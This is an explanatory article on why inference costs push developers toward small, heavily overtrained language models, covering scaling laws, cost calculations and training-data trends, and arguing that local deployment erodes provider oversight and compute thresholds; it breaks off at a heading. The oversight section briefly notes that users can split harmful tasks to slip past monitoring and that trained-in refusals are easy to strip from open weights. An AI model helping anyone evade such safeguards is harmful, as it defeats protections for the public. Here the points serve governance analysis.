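# Small, heavily trained AI models: why inference costs favour them and what they do to deployment oversight

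## Model size, running cost and who can see a model being used

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what should come next. A developer trains the model once and then runs it for months or years to answer requests. The balance between training and running costs affects how large a model the developer builds. The largest models need a data centre, while a small one may fit on a laptop. This matters for AI safety because many measures against misuse depend on a company running the model on its own servers, where it can see and refuse requests.

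### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A model consists mostly of parameters, or weights, which are numbers that start out random and that training adjusts until the model predicts well. N is the number of parameters. Meta's Llama 3 family, released in 2024, includes models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Models process and produce text as tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token across a huge body of text, and an algorithm corrects the parameters after each batch. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions. Running the finished model is called inference.

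The usual unit of computing work is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, a model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOP per token for inference, counting tokens in both the prompt and the answer, and about 6N FLOP per token for training. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP.

Both rules go back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). *CWM* (2025), Meta's paper on a model for writing code, explains the reasoning. When a token passes through a model with N parameters, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how the parameters should change. This pass takes about twice as much computation, or 4N operations, because it computes corrections with respect to both the parameters and the inputs. Training therefore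 takes about 6N operations per token.

The rules leave out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. This is a small part of the total for short texts. According to the formula in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), its share rises with text length and falls with the cube root of N, so 2N underestimates the total computation most when a small model processes a long document.

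Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. The rule gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

Running that model takes 2 × 8 × 10⁹, or 16 billion, FLOP per token. The bill for use therefore catches up with the bill for training after 45 trillion tokens, three times the training data. A service that handled 100 billion tokens a day would get there in about fifteen months. The 405-billion-parameter model costs some fifty times as much per token. (It also offers a check on the arithmetic. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, for which the rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure that appears in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).)

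### The Chinchilla result and the word "overtrained"

Around 2020, developers used most of any extra computing budget to make models larger. The advice at the time was that a developer with ten times the computing budget should train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers trained many of the big models of those years on roughly 300 billion tokens, whatever the model's size.

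Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this was a poor use of the money. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and asked which combination of size and data gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) One of their three methods was to fit a formula to the results:

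L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. Because the compute budget, 6ND, is fixed, a larger model must be trained on less data, and the best split depends on the exponents α and β, whose estimates were close to each other. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that when the exponents are about equal, the best model size and amount of data grow at about the same rate as the budget increases, so the ratio between them hardly changes. That ratio is around 20 tokens per parameter.

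Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly everything the researchers measured, though they acknowledged that they had compared only one pair of large training runs.

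This split is now called "Chinchilla-optimal". It gives the best model for a fixed training budget, but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer who expects heavy use may spend more on training than this split requires to get a smaller, equally capable model. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) reworked the scaling laws in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* to include the running cost.

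A model is overtrained if it has been trained on more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla-optimal number. This is different from being overfitted, which means that a model has learned its training text too closely and does worse on anything new. Overtraining is deliberate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes it as a way to get a small model that is cheap to run, and uses "undertrained" for models with fewer tokens per parameter than the optimal number, such as Gopher.

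Meta (2024) put the Chinchilla-optimal amount of training data for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 at about 200 billion tokens. It used about 75 times as much, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, and found the model still improving at the end. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the same 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP would have trained a model of about 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. Meta said a larger model could match the small one with less training compute, but the small one is much cheaper at inference. Other developers now routinely train small models well past the Chinchilla-optimal point too. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, checked 257 models and found a median of 1,040 tokens per parameter among ordinary models of 1 to 10 billion parameters.

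### Where a model runs, and how it gets smaller

In a hosted deployment, the model runs on a provider's servers. Users reach it through an app or a programming interface (API) that lets other software send it requests. The provider handles every prompt and answer.

In a local deployment, the model runs on hardware the user controls, such as a phone, a laptop or a rented machine, so prompts need not pass through the developer's systems.

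An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. A developer can release a closed model's parameters at any time but cannot undo the release, because other people already have copies.

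Being small, having public weights and running locally are separate properties of a model, though they often go together and people tend to treat them as one. Meta announced that cloud companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft would serve Llama 3, so many people were going to use this open-weight model as a hosted service. Meta's download page for the 8-billion-parameter version also gives commands for running it on one's own computer. The file is the same whether it is on a cloud company's machine or the user's. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial compute and expertise to serve, so most people who could legally download them cannot run them. A phone maker can also build a small model into its devices without publishing the weights.

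There are also several ways to make a model cheaper or more compact, and they save different things.

A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into blocks, called "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. *Estimation*, a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, counts only these when calculating compute, but all the parameters still have to be stored. A model with 100 billion parameters, 5 billion of them active, does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary 5-billion-parameter model but needs twenty times the memory. A model can therefore be cheap to run in a data centre but too large for a phone's memory.

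Quantization means storing each parameter with fewer bits. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which many laptops have free. Quantization loses some precision, and the loss tends to grow as the number of bits falls.

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so that the small model picks up some of what the large one learned. Meta did something similar when it used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller Llama models during post-training.

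### Deployment oversight and compute thresholds

Deployment oversight is what a provider can do about a model already in use. The provider can log requests and scan them for signs of abuse. It can enforce its rules of use by blocking particular requests or closing the accounts of people who keep making them. It can also correct or withdraw the model. On a hosted service, changing one installation does this for every user at once.

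None of this works perfectly even when the provider has full control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by many experts, notes that users can get around monitoring by breaking a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. Filters on inputs and outputs are very effective against accidental harm and casual misuse, but they use extra compute and determined attackers can sometimes get past them.

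Once the weights are public, the developer loses most of these controls over the downloaded copies. Websites that distribute models can take one down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can still use or share it. Behaviour the developer trained into the model, such as refusing dangerous requests, remains in the copies, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such safeguards as relatively easy to remove.

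A compute threshold works much earlier. It is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP set in the European Union's AI Act. It is meant to identify the few models that most deserve scrutiny without testing every model first. Training compute suits this purpose because developers can estimate it before training begins, from N and D alone, and because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. The filter is rough, since two models with the same training compute can differ considerably in capability, and the figure does not reflect how many people will use a model or where.

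### The argument

Put together, these pieces suggest a worry about where the economics of AI is heading. It runs in four steps:

1. Heavy use favours small models, because a smaller model saves money on every token.
2. Small models can run locally.
3. Local use escapes the provider, who can no longer watch it, enforce rules or withdraw the model.
4. Small models also fall below compute thresholds, so the law does not pick them out either.

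If all four premises hold, commercial pressure alone would move capable AI beyond both kinds of control, without anyone deciding that it should. This conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that the small models are capable enough for the loss of oversight to matter.

Each step can fail independently. The first depends on a forecast, because a developer has to choose the model's size before knowing how popular it will be. It also shows only that models should be smaller than they would otherwise have been. A company that trains a model with 400 billion parameters instead of a trillion has followed this logic, but its model still needs a data centre.

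Users may have hardware that can run a small model, but they also need its weights, and many small models are available only from their makers. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, released Claude Haiku and GPT-4o mini as hosted services, without downloadable weights. (Neither company gives parameter counts, so their small size is a guess based on their low prices.) The saving on inference then goes to the provider, which can still monitor use just as it could with a large model and may have more money to spend on filters.

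The third step holds best for a downloaded model on a machine with no connection to anyone else. It is weaker where the user rents the machine or reaches an open-weight model through another company's service. In those cases the developer can't see the model being used, but the company running it could still monitor its use.

Thresholds apply to training compute, which depends on both model size and the amount of training data, so overtraining raises it. Under the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model would need less than 10²² FLOP. Meta trained its version on 15 trillion tokens, which took more than ninety times as much compute but still only about a fourteenth of the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Reaching that threshold at the same size would have taken over 200 trillion tokens. A 70-billion-parameter model also trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to 6.3 ×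 10²⁴ FLOP, which is much closer to the threshold but still below it. Distillation complicates the count further, because the 6ND estimate (six times parameters times training tokens) for the small model omits the compute used to train the large model it learned from.

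## Why heavy use favours smaller models trained for longer

Each parameter adds to the cost of training a model and to the cost of processing every token once the model is in use, while each extra training token adds only to the cost of training. How far it makes sense to shrink a model to save on inference depends on how well more training data can make up for having fewer parameters.

Sardana and colleagues turned this into a minimisation problem. Where Hoffmann and colleagues had fixed the training budget, Sardana's team fixed the loss and looked for the cheapest way to reach it, counting both bills:

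minimise 6ND + 2N·D_inf, subject to E + A/N^α + B/D^β = ℓ

D_inf is the total number of prompt and answer tokens the model will process over its lifetime, and ℓ is the loss the developer wants. Two models with the same loss count as equally good and get the same amount of use.

### What shrinking a model costs

Hoffmann and colleagues published the exponents α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which are enough to calculate how much more it costs to train a smaller model to perform as well as a larger one.

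At the Chinchilla-optimal point, a slightly larger model trained on slightly less data would perform equally well, so αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The ratio of the size term, A/N^α, to the data term, B/D^β, is therefore β/α, or 0.28/0.34. The size term makes up 45.2% of the loss above the floor E, and the data term makes up the other 54.8%.

Now multiply the model's size by s and its training data by t. The loss stays the same if

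0.452/s^0.34 + 0.548/t^0.28 = 1.

Halving the model's size (s = 0.5) multiplies the size term by 2^0.34, or 1.27, which raises it from 0.452 to 0.572. To keep the sum of the two terms at 1, the data term has to fall from 0.548 to 0.428, which is 78% of its old value. The data term shrinks slowly as data grows, so this takes about 2.42 times as many tokens. Training compute is proportional to size times data, so it rises by a factor of 0.5 × 2.42 = 1.21, an increase of 21%.

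Shrinking the model further quickly increases the training compute it needs. At 30% of the optimal size, the size term reaches 0.68, and the model needs about 6.9 times the tokens and twice the compute. Near 10%, the size term alone uses up the whole allowance, so no amount of data is enough.

These figures inherit a mistake in the original fit. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the Chinchilla data points by reading positions and colours off a published plot, then fitted the formula again. They got α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original optimiser had stopped too early, which one of the lead authors of the Chinchilla paper confirmed, and rounding β to two decimals made things worse. The corrected exponents make shrinking dearer:

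| Size relative to the optimum | Tokens, published exponents | Training compute, published exponents | Tokens, corrected exponents | Training compute, corrected exponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.4× | 1.03× | 1.4× | 1.03× |
| 50% | 2.4× | 1.21× | 2.5× | 1.26× |
| 30% | 6.9× | 2.1× | 8.7× | 2.6× |
| 20% | 26× | 5.3× | 70× | 14× |
| Size below which no amount of data suffices | about 10% | about 10% | about 15% | about 15% |

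The blog Educating Silicon did the same calculation with rounded versions of the corrected exponents and got similar numbers. The two fits give similar results for modest shrinking, which takes little extra compute under both, but they differ widely for drastic shrinking, where a small change in an exponent nearly triples the compute needed.

The correction also explains why an example that follows uses more than the familiar 20 training tokens per parameter. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the published coefficients imply an optimum of about 70 for a model the size of Chinchilla, while the corrected ones imply 20. By the formula in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is proportional to compute raised to the power (α − β)/(α + β). With the published values of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, the ratio rises by about a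 quarter with every tenfold increase in compute. Sardana and colleagues used the published fit, so their "Chinchilla-style" model with 13 billion parameters gets 577 billion training tokens, or 44 per parameter.

### When the smaller model pays for itself

Suppose a developer wants the quality of that 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens in use. The developer could instead train a 7-billion-parameter model, which is 54% of the size. By the formula above, the smaller model needs 2.15 times as much training data, or about 1.24 trillion tokens, to reach the same loss.

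| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 577 billion | 1.24 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 4.5 × 10²² FLOP | 5.2 × 10²² FLOP |
| Inference compute for 2 trillion tokens | 5.2 × 10²² FLOP | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP |
| Total | 9.7 × 10²² FLOP | 8.0 × 10²² FLOP |

The smaller model takes 0.7 × 10²² FLOP more to train and 2.4 × 10²² FLOP less to run. The net saving is 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 17% of the total, as Sardana and colleagues report. The saving grows with demand. To match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model over 10 trillion tokens of use, they find that a developer should train a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times the data, which saves 28%.

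No general formula gives the best size once inference counts, so the researchers found it numerically. The condition that the best size must meet is simple enough, though:

αA/N^α = (βB/D^β) × (1 + D_inf/3D)

The bracket measures how much future use increases the compute needed per parameter. Without inference, it equals 1 and the condition is the Chinchilla one. If the model will process three times as many tokens as it trained on, each parameter effectively needs twice as much compute. If it will process far fewer, little changes. For example, to match the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model with 200 billion tokens of use, the best choice is 5.4 billion parameters, which saves only 2.6%.

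Counting FLOP probably understates the case for small models, because a FLOP spent on inference often costs more than one spent on training. During training, a chip typically does useful arithmetic at 40–60% of its peak speed. When a model writes an answer, it produces tokens one at a time, and the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. Utilisation can drop to around 1%. Sardana and colleagues recalculated in dollars, assuming 50% utilisation for training and for reading prompts, 1% for writing answers, and 2023 chip rental prices. If the target is again the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model, but with 5 trillion tokens of use, minimising FLOP gives a model with 16.4 billion parameters and saves 16%, while minimising dollars gives one with 8.6 billion parameters, trained on 12.1 trillion tokens, and cuts the total cost from $10.8 million to $4.5 million.

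One percent is at the pessimistic end, however, because a busy provider answers many users at once and can load the parameters from memory once for the whole batch. The dollar figures therefore fit a lightly used server better than a popular one. For a large service, the right answer presumably lies between the two calculations.

### Training far past the usual range

All of this relies on a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted mostly to models with no more than about 100 training tokens per parameter. Heavy use raises the optimal ratio to hundreds or thousands, where the formula might be wrong.

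Sardana and colleagues therefore trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, using 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter and never repeating data. Loss kept falling as the number of tokens per parameter rose, though each further reduction took far more tokens than the last. Average scores also improved on a large set of tests covering areas such as general knowledge, reading comprehension and arithmetic. The researchers saw no plateau, so their results did not support an earlier suggestion that models below about 30% of the optimal size can never match the performance of an optimally sized model.

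Only the smallest model was trained on as many as 10,000 tokens per parameter. The maximum was 500 for the 2.5-billion-parameter model and 20 for the 6-billion-parameter model. So the evidence for extreme overtraining comes from very small models.

When the researchers fitted the formula only to those of the same runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated how much the longer runs would benefit from extra data. Under the shrinking calculation, a model at one fifth of the optimal size needs about 1.4 times the training compute with the coefficients from that fit, and about 2.4 times with those from the fit to all 47 runs. (Both figures are lower than those in the table above, but the team used different data and a different architecture, so only the gap between the two figures means much.) Even the fit to all the runs did not match the longest runs of the smallest model. A developer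 who plans a heavily overtrained model from ordinary scaling experiments can expect somewhat less benefit from the extra data than the formula predicts.

### Many attempts at each question

The analysis so far is based on one answer per request. Many systems now make several attempts at a hard question and pick one, and a smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) included repeated attempts in the problem of choosing model size and training length, and called the result Train-to-Test scaling.

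Their measure of success is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is right. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 10% on every question, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one right answer. A model with a 20% chance on half of the questions and none on the rest also averages 10%, but ten attempts bring it only to 45%, because extra attempts don't help on questions it can't answer. One version of the scaling law therefore models the spread of difficulty across questions. The other adds a term, G/k^γ, to the loss formula, so that predicted loss falls as attempts increase.

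Roberts and colleagues then set two separate limits, one for training and one for use:

6ND ≤ C_train and 2Nk ≤ C_inf

The second limit gives k = C_inf/(2N), so a model half the size gets twice as many attempts. They fitted both versions to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. The eight tasks included existing tests of reading and school science, and four sets of simple completions the team generated with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Under both versions, the optimal models were far smaller and more heavily trained than the Chinchilla-optimal ones.

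The researchers tested the recommendation by fitting the laws only to 85 existing models, then comparing their predictions with the results of 21 new models trained far past the usual range. The loss version was off by 2.8% on average and the accuracy version by 8.4%, and both were somewhat too optimistic. A running budget of 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per token allows about one attempt with a 901-million-parameter model or 27 with a 37-million-parameter model. Under that budget, the best overtrained model beat the best Chinchilla-style model on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model scored 49.9%, against 27.3% for one with 455 million. On simple arithmetic reasoning, the scores were 57.9% and 18.4%.

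In other wins, both models almost always failed. On ARC-Easy, a set of elementary science questions, the winning score was 0.14%, against 0.07%. Guessing would get 25% on a four-way multiple-choice test, but the researchers did not show the models the options or sample any answers. They computed pass@k from the probability each model gave to the exact wording of the correct answer. This is a reasonable way to compare tiny models, but it is weak evidence of whether twenty-seven attempts by a small model would help someone with a real question.

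The team also fine-tuned the models, meaning they trained them further on a particular task. They did this in two ways on three of the tasks, and the overtrained models stayed ahead each time. On SciQ, another science test, the narrower of the two leads was 66.8% to 57.6%. Fine-tuning somewhat reduced the ideal amount of overtraining, which Roberts and colleagues connect to earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune. They did not try reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training rewards its successes. When asked about post-training in a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Train-to-Test (T²) Scaling Laws* (2026), Roberts said that a law covering it "may be the next paper."

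### Unknown demand and limited data

Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025), in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, call the calculation impractical because it needs a forecast of lifetime demand. Such forecasts can be wrong. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, thinks demand after GPT-4's release in 2023 probably far exceeded what providers had expected.

In the 13-billion-parameter example, though, the two possible mistakes differ greatly in size. If the developer trains the smaller model and nobody uses it, the developer wastes 0.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 16% of the larger model's training compute. If the developer trains the larger model and it processes 10 trillion tokens, training and use together take 59% more compute than the smaller model would have needed. The break-even point is about 590 billion tokens of use, so the developer needs only a fair idea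 of whether use will exceed that. A developer who is unsure about demand therefore has reason to shrink the model moderately rather than not at all.

Bian and colleagues make two other points that seem stronger. The first is that parameter count is a rough guide to speed. One model can take 3.5 times as long to answer as another of the same size, because a chip has to work through a model's layers in order. A wide model with few layers therefore finishes sooner than a narrow one with many. The second is that developers often pick a size to fit the memory of a particular device. A developer who wants a model that runs on a phone chooses a parameter count that fits, then trains for as long as the budget allows. The result is still an overtrained small model, but the developer chose its size for local deployment rather than to save on a provider's servers.

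Long training also needs a lot of text, and Sardana and colleagues assume that the developer never runs out. Some developers have trained on very large amounts of general text. Roberts, in the talk published by Snorkel AI, cites a model with 350 million parameters that Liquid AI trained on 28 trillion tokens, or about 80,000 per parameter. Good text in mathematics, code or a less common language is much scarcer, so a developer may have to reuse it.

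Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, studied what happens then. They trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, with up to 16 passes over the same text. Repeated text still helped, but it also caused overfitting, and each extra pass did more damage than the one before. Their simplest formula adds a penalty to the Chinchilla loss:

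P × R × N/U

R is the number of repeat passes, U is the number of unique tokens and P is a constant fitted to the data. The penalty grows with model size, but at a fixed training budget a small model needs many more passes to use up the compute, and this turned out to matter more. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best choice under the Chinchilla formula, which counts repeated text as new, is 700 million parameters and 10 passes. Under the new law, it is 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes. The larger model predicted text clearly better, with a perplexity of 17.7 against 20.4 (lower is better).

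This doesn't overturn the case for small models, since Lovelace and colleagues left out inference costs, and a developer with enough users might still accept a worse model that is cheap to run. But once fresh data runs out, developers can no longer use extra tokens to make up for missing parameters at the rate shown in the table. Better training methods can push that limit back. Strengthening weight decay, a standard technique that discourages large parameter values, cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%.

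### Whether equal loss means equal quality

The calculation treats two models with the same loss as interchangeable. This seems about right on average, since loss and average test score moved closely together in the 47 runs of Sardana and colleagues. Individual skills are harder to predict from loss, partly because all the models were so small that they scored close to nothing on some of the harder tests. Bian and colleagues found that models with similar losses still differed on particular tasks, so they suggest training several promising candidates and testing them before choosing one.

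If overtrained models really are harder to fine-tune, a small model can match a large one at the end of pre-training but fall behind as the developer turns them into assistants. The table's figures for shrinking a model cover only pre-training, and could well be higher for the finished product.

### Finding the right answer among many attempts

Repeated sampling also has a weakness, because it needs a way to pick the right answer from the attempts. pass@k counts a success whenever any attempt is right, but a user wants one answer. Picking it out is easy for a computer-checked proof, but not for most questions.

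Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers limits what resampling can achieve. Suppose a model gets a programming problem right in 10% of attempts, and the tests pass every right program but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 right programs and 45 wrong ones pass. The program the model submits is therefore right only 69% of the time, however many attempts it makes. On two common coding benchmarks with incomplete tests, Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models also produced more of these false passes, so no amount of resampling could match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong model. When wrong answers are penalised, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

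*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found the same gap. Across 20 model set-ups, the median pass@k rose from 56% with one attempt to 82% with 80 attempts. The set-up that was most accurate on a single attempt, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, produced at least one right answer in 80 attempts 92% of the time. Its most common answer was right only 78% of the time, compared with 76% for a single attempt. With one selection method, more attempts made the submitted answers worse.

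Small models seem to be particularly bad at picking out a correct attempt. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models judged 32 attempts at tasks on a computer's command line. On the harder of two test sets, picking at random would succeed 21.6% of the time and picking perfectly 56.2%. The large model GLM-5.2 closed 65% of that gap, while the small models closed 41–45%. A provider could have a large model check the small one's work, but it would then have to pay to run both. Better checking also doesn't always help. In the main experiment of *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), which used real software bugs from the SWE-bench benchmark, most of the remaining failures had no correct attempt to find.

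### What an attempt really costs

Under the limit 2Nk, the compute for an attempt is proportional to the number of parameters. This is reasonable for answers of a few words, like those in the tasks that Roberts and colleagues used. It fails for models that reason at length before they answer, because the compute needed to relate each token to earlier ones is no longer small. The chip also has to fetch stored data about all the earlier tokens from memory every time the model writes a new one.

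Small models save surprisingly little of the memory needed to keep track of past tokens. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for the Qwen3 family. The version with 0.6 billion parameters takes up 1.2 gigabytes, but needs another 3.5 gigabytes to keep track of 32,000 tokens. The version with 32 billion parameters is over fifty times as large, but needs 8 gigabytes to keep track of the same text, little more than twice as much.

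When Sadhukhan and colleagues counted these costs on competition mathematics, the advice changed. Up to about 14 billion parameters, extra compute helped more when spent on a larger model than on longer reasoning or more attempts. Above that size, more attempts became the better use of compute. In a second family of models, the switch came at 7 billion. These figures depend on the hardware and on how the model looks back over its text, and Sadhukhan and colleagues propose a less demanding way of doing that. Still, the figures give a good reason to doubt that long reasoning favours the very smallest models. Erdil, using a different argument, also expects larger models to gain more as the compute for each question grows, because small ones lose track of long texts or miss the patterns that hard problems need.

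### Extrapolating from models under a billion parameters

The largest training runs behind the Train-to-Test laws used 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Roberts and colleagues extend their forecasts to 10²⁵ FLOP, about 390,000 times as much. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested a much shorter extrapolation. It fitted the Chinchilla formula to low-compute runs, used it to predict the loss of runs with 50 times the compute, and found that the predictions got worse as the gap widened.

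Liquid AI's model lies close to the forecast, as Roberts pointed out in the talk. This shows that one company made a choice like the one recommended under the law, but it doesn't show that the choice was the best available. The company may have had other reasons, such as fitting the model onto a small device. A proper test would train several models of different sizes at a much larger budget and compare them under the same running cost. Roberts and colleagues list larger-scale validation among their next steps.

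Heavy use favours smaller models under either fit, because every parameter adds to running costs at any scale, but how much smaller depends on the fit. Training a model half its Chinchilla-optimal size to the same performance needs about a quarter more compute even on the less favourable fit, and a popular service quickly saves that much on inference. Cutting the model to a fifth could require five or fourteen times as much training compute, depending on the fit, which a developer could justify only with enormous demand or a device with very little memory.

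## What prices and training data show about the shift

If developers shrink models to save on inference, the public record should show models trained on more than the Chinchilla-optimal 20 tokens per parameter, and the price of a given level of performance falling as smaller models reach it. Both have happened, though each also has other causes.

### Tokens per parameter since 2022

According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the number of training tokens per active parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1 times a year since 2022. By August 2025, recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla-optimal ratio. The data behind the trend, also from Epoch AI, include these models:

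| Model | Date | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| BLOOM-176B | July 2022 | 0.4 trillion | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 2 trillion | 29 | 29 |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 214 | 214 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 18 trillion | 554 | 554 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 22 |
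| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 484 | 16 |

The early part of this trend has little to do with inference. The ratio rose tenfold from BLOOM to Chinchilla, equal to two years of growth at Epoch AI's rate, but a developer who cared only about training costs would also have wanted that increase. Only the rise beyond 20 tokens per parameter supports the theory that inference costs favour small, heavily trained models, and that rise has been large.

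Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, measured the same shift by size. He compared each model's parameter count with the Chinchilla-optimal count for its training compute, and found that the ratio falls by a factor of 0.58 a year, which halves it about every 15 months. This is almost exactly what Epoch AI's figure implies. If a model has r tokens per parameter, its training compute is 6rN², so its size relative to the Chinchilla-optimal model with the same compute is

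N/N_opt = √(20/r).

When r grows 3.1 times, the relative size falls to about 0.57 (1/√3.1) of its earlier value. The two studies probably cover many of the same models, so they count as one piece of evidence.

The ratio can fall without models getting smaller. The optimal size grows with the square root of the training budget, so a developer whose budget triples every year can keep N constant and still follow the 0.58 trend. Meta kept its model at 70 billion parameters between Llama 2 and Llama 3 and used 7.5 times as much text. Alibaba trained three successive Qwen models of about 72 billion parameters on 3, 7 and 18 trillion tokens within ten months. Both companies used their extra compute to train on more data, which is the better choice when a model will be heavily used, but the models still needed powerful hardware.

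Sardana and colleagues give a condition for the best model size, which can be solved for expected use. By that condition, a ratio of 400 training tokens per parameter is optimal if the model will process 4.5 times as many tokens as it trained on, using the published Chinchilla exponents, or 5.7 times using the corrected ones. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need to process 70 to 85 trillion. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites Google's claim that it serves 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, or about 100 trillion a day. A ratio of 400 therefore looks modest for a very popular model.

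However, developers don't seem to adjust the ratio to demand. Meta trained the 7-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 2 on the same 2 trillion tokens, which gave them ratios of 286 and 29 tokens per parameter. In the wider survey by Huang and colleagues, the median ratio for ordinary models is 6,800 below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 from 1 to 10 billion, and 210 between 10 and 100 billion. At those medians, models with 0.5, 5 and 30 billion parameters would have trained on 3.4, 5.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens, so the training data less than doubles while model size grows sixtyfold. Many developers seem to collect as much good text as they can and train every size on most of it, which leaves small models heavily overtrained whether or not anyone forecast their use.

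### The small models of 2026

Developers of models for phones and laptops have gone much further:

| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | January 2026 | 1.2 billion | 28 trillion | 23,000 |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | May 2026 | 8.3 billion (1.5 billion active) | 38 trillion | 4,600 (25,000 per active parameter) |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | August 2026 | 2.6 billion | 34 trillion | 13,000 |
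| MNN-Pocket-0.3B | November 2026 | 0.3 billion | 4.1 trillion | 14,000 |

Liquid AI makes the three LFM models. It trained its previous 1.2-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-8B-A1B* reports that the model was trained on 38 trillion tokens, up from 12 trillion for the version released seven months earlier.

Savings on a provider's servers can't easily explain ratios like these. Under the same condition as before, 13,000 tokens per parameter would be optimal only if LFM2.5-2.6B processed between 600 trillion and a quadrillion tokens. This estimate is rough because the formula is unreliable so far outside the range of the original experiments. Liquid AI wouldn't pay for most of that use anyway. Liquid AI's *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* (2026) advertises a model that fits in under 2.5 gigabytes of memory and lets developers "scale usage without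 a cloud inference bill". The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) also mentions lower cloud costs, along with privacy, quick responses and offline use. In these cases, the device's memory probably determined the model's size.

*IronLLM* (2026), which describes a small model for robots and other devices, argues that a model with little capacity benefits more from well-chosen text than from a larger volume. The model's developers started with a pool of nearly 20 trillion tokens and used only 6.2 trillion, about a sixth of what Alibaba used for its Qwen3 models. Even so, 6.2 trillion tokens would be Chinchilla-optimal for a model with 310 billion parameters.

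### How to measure a fall in price

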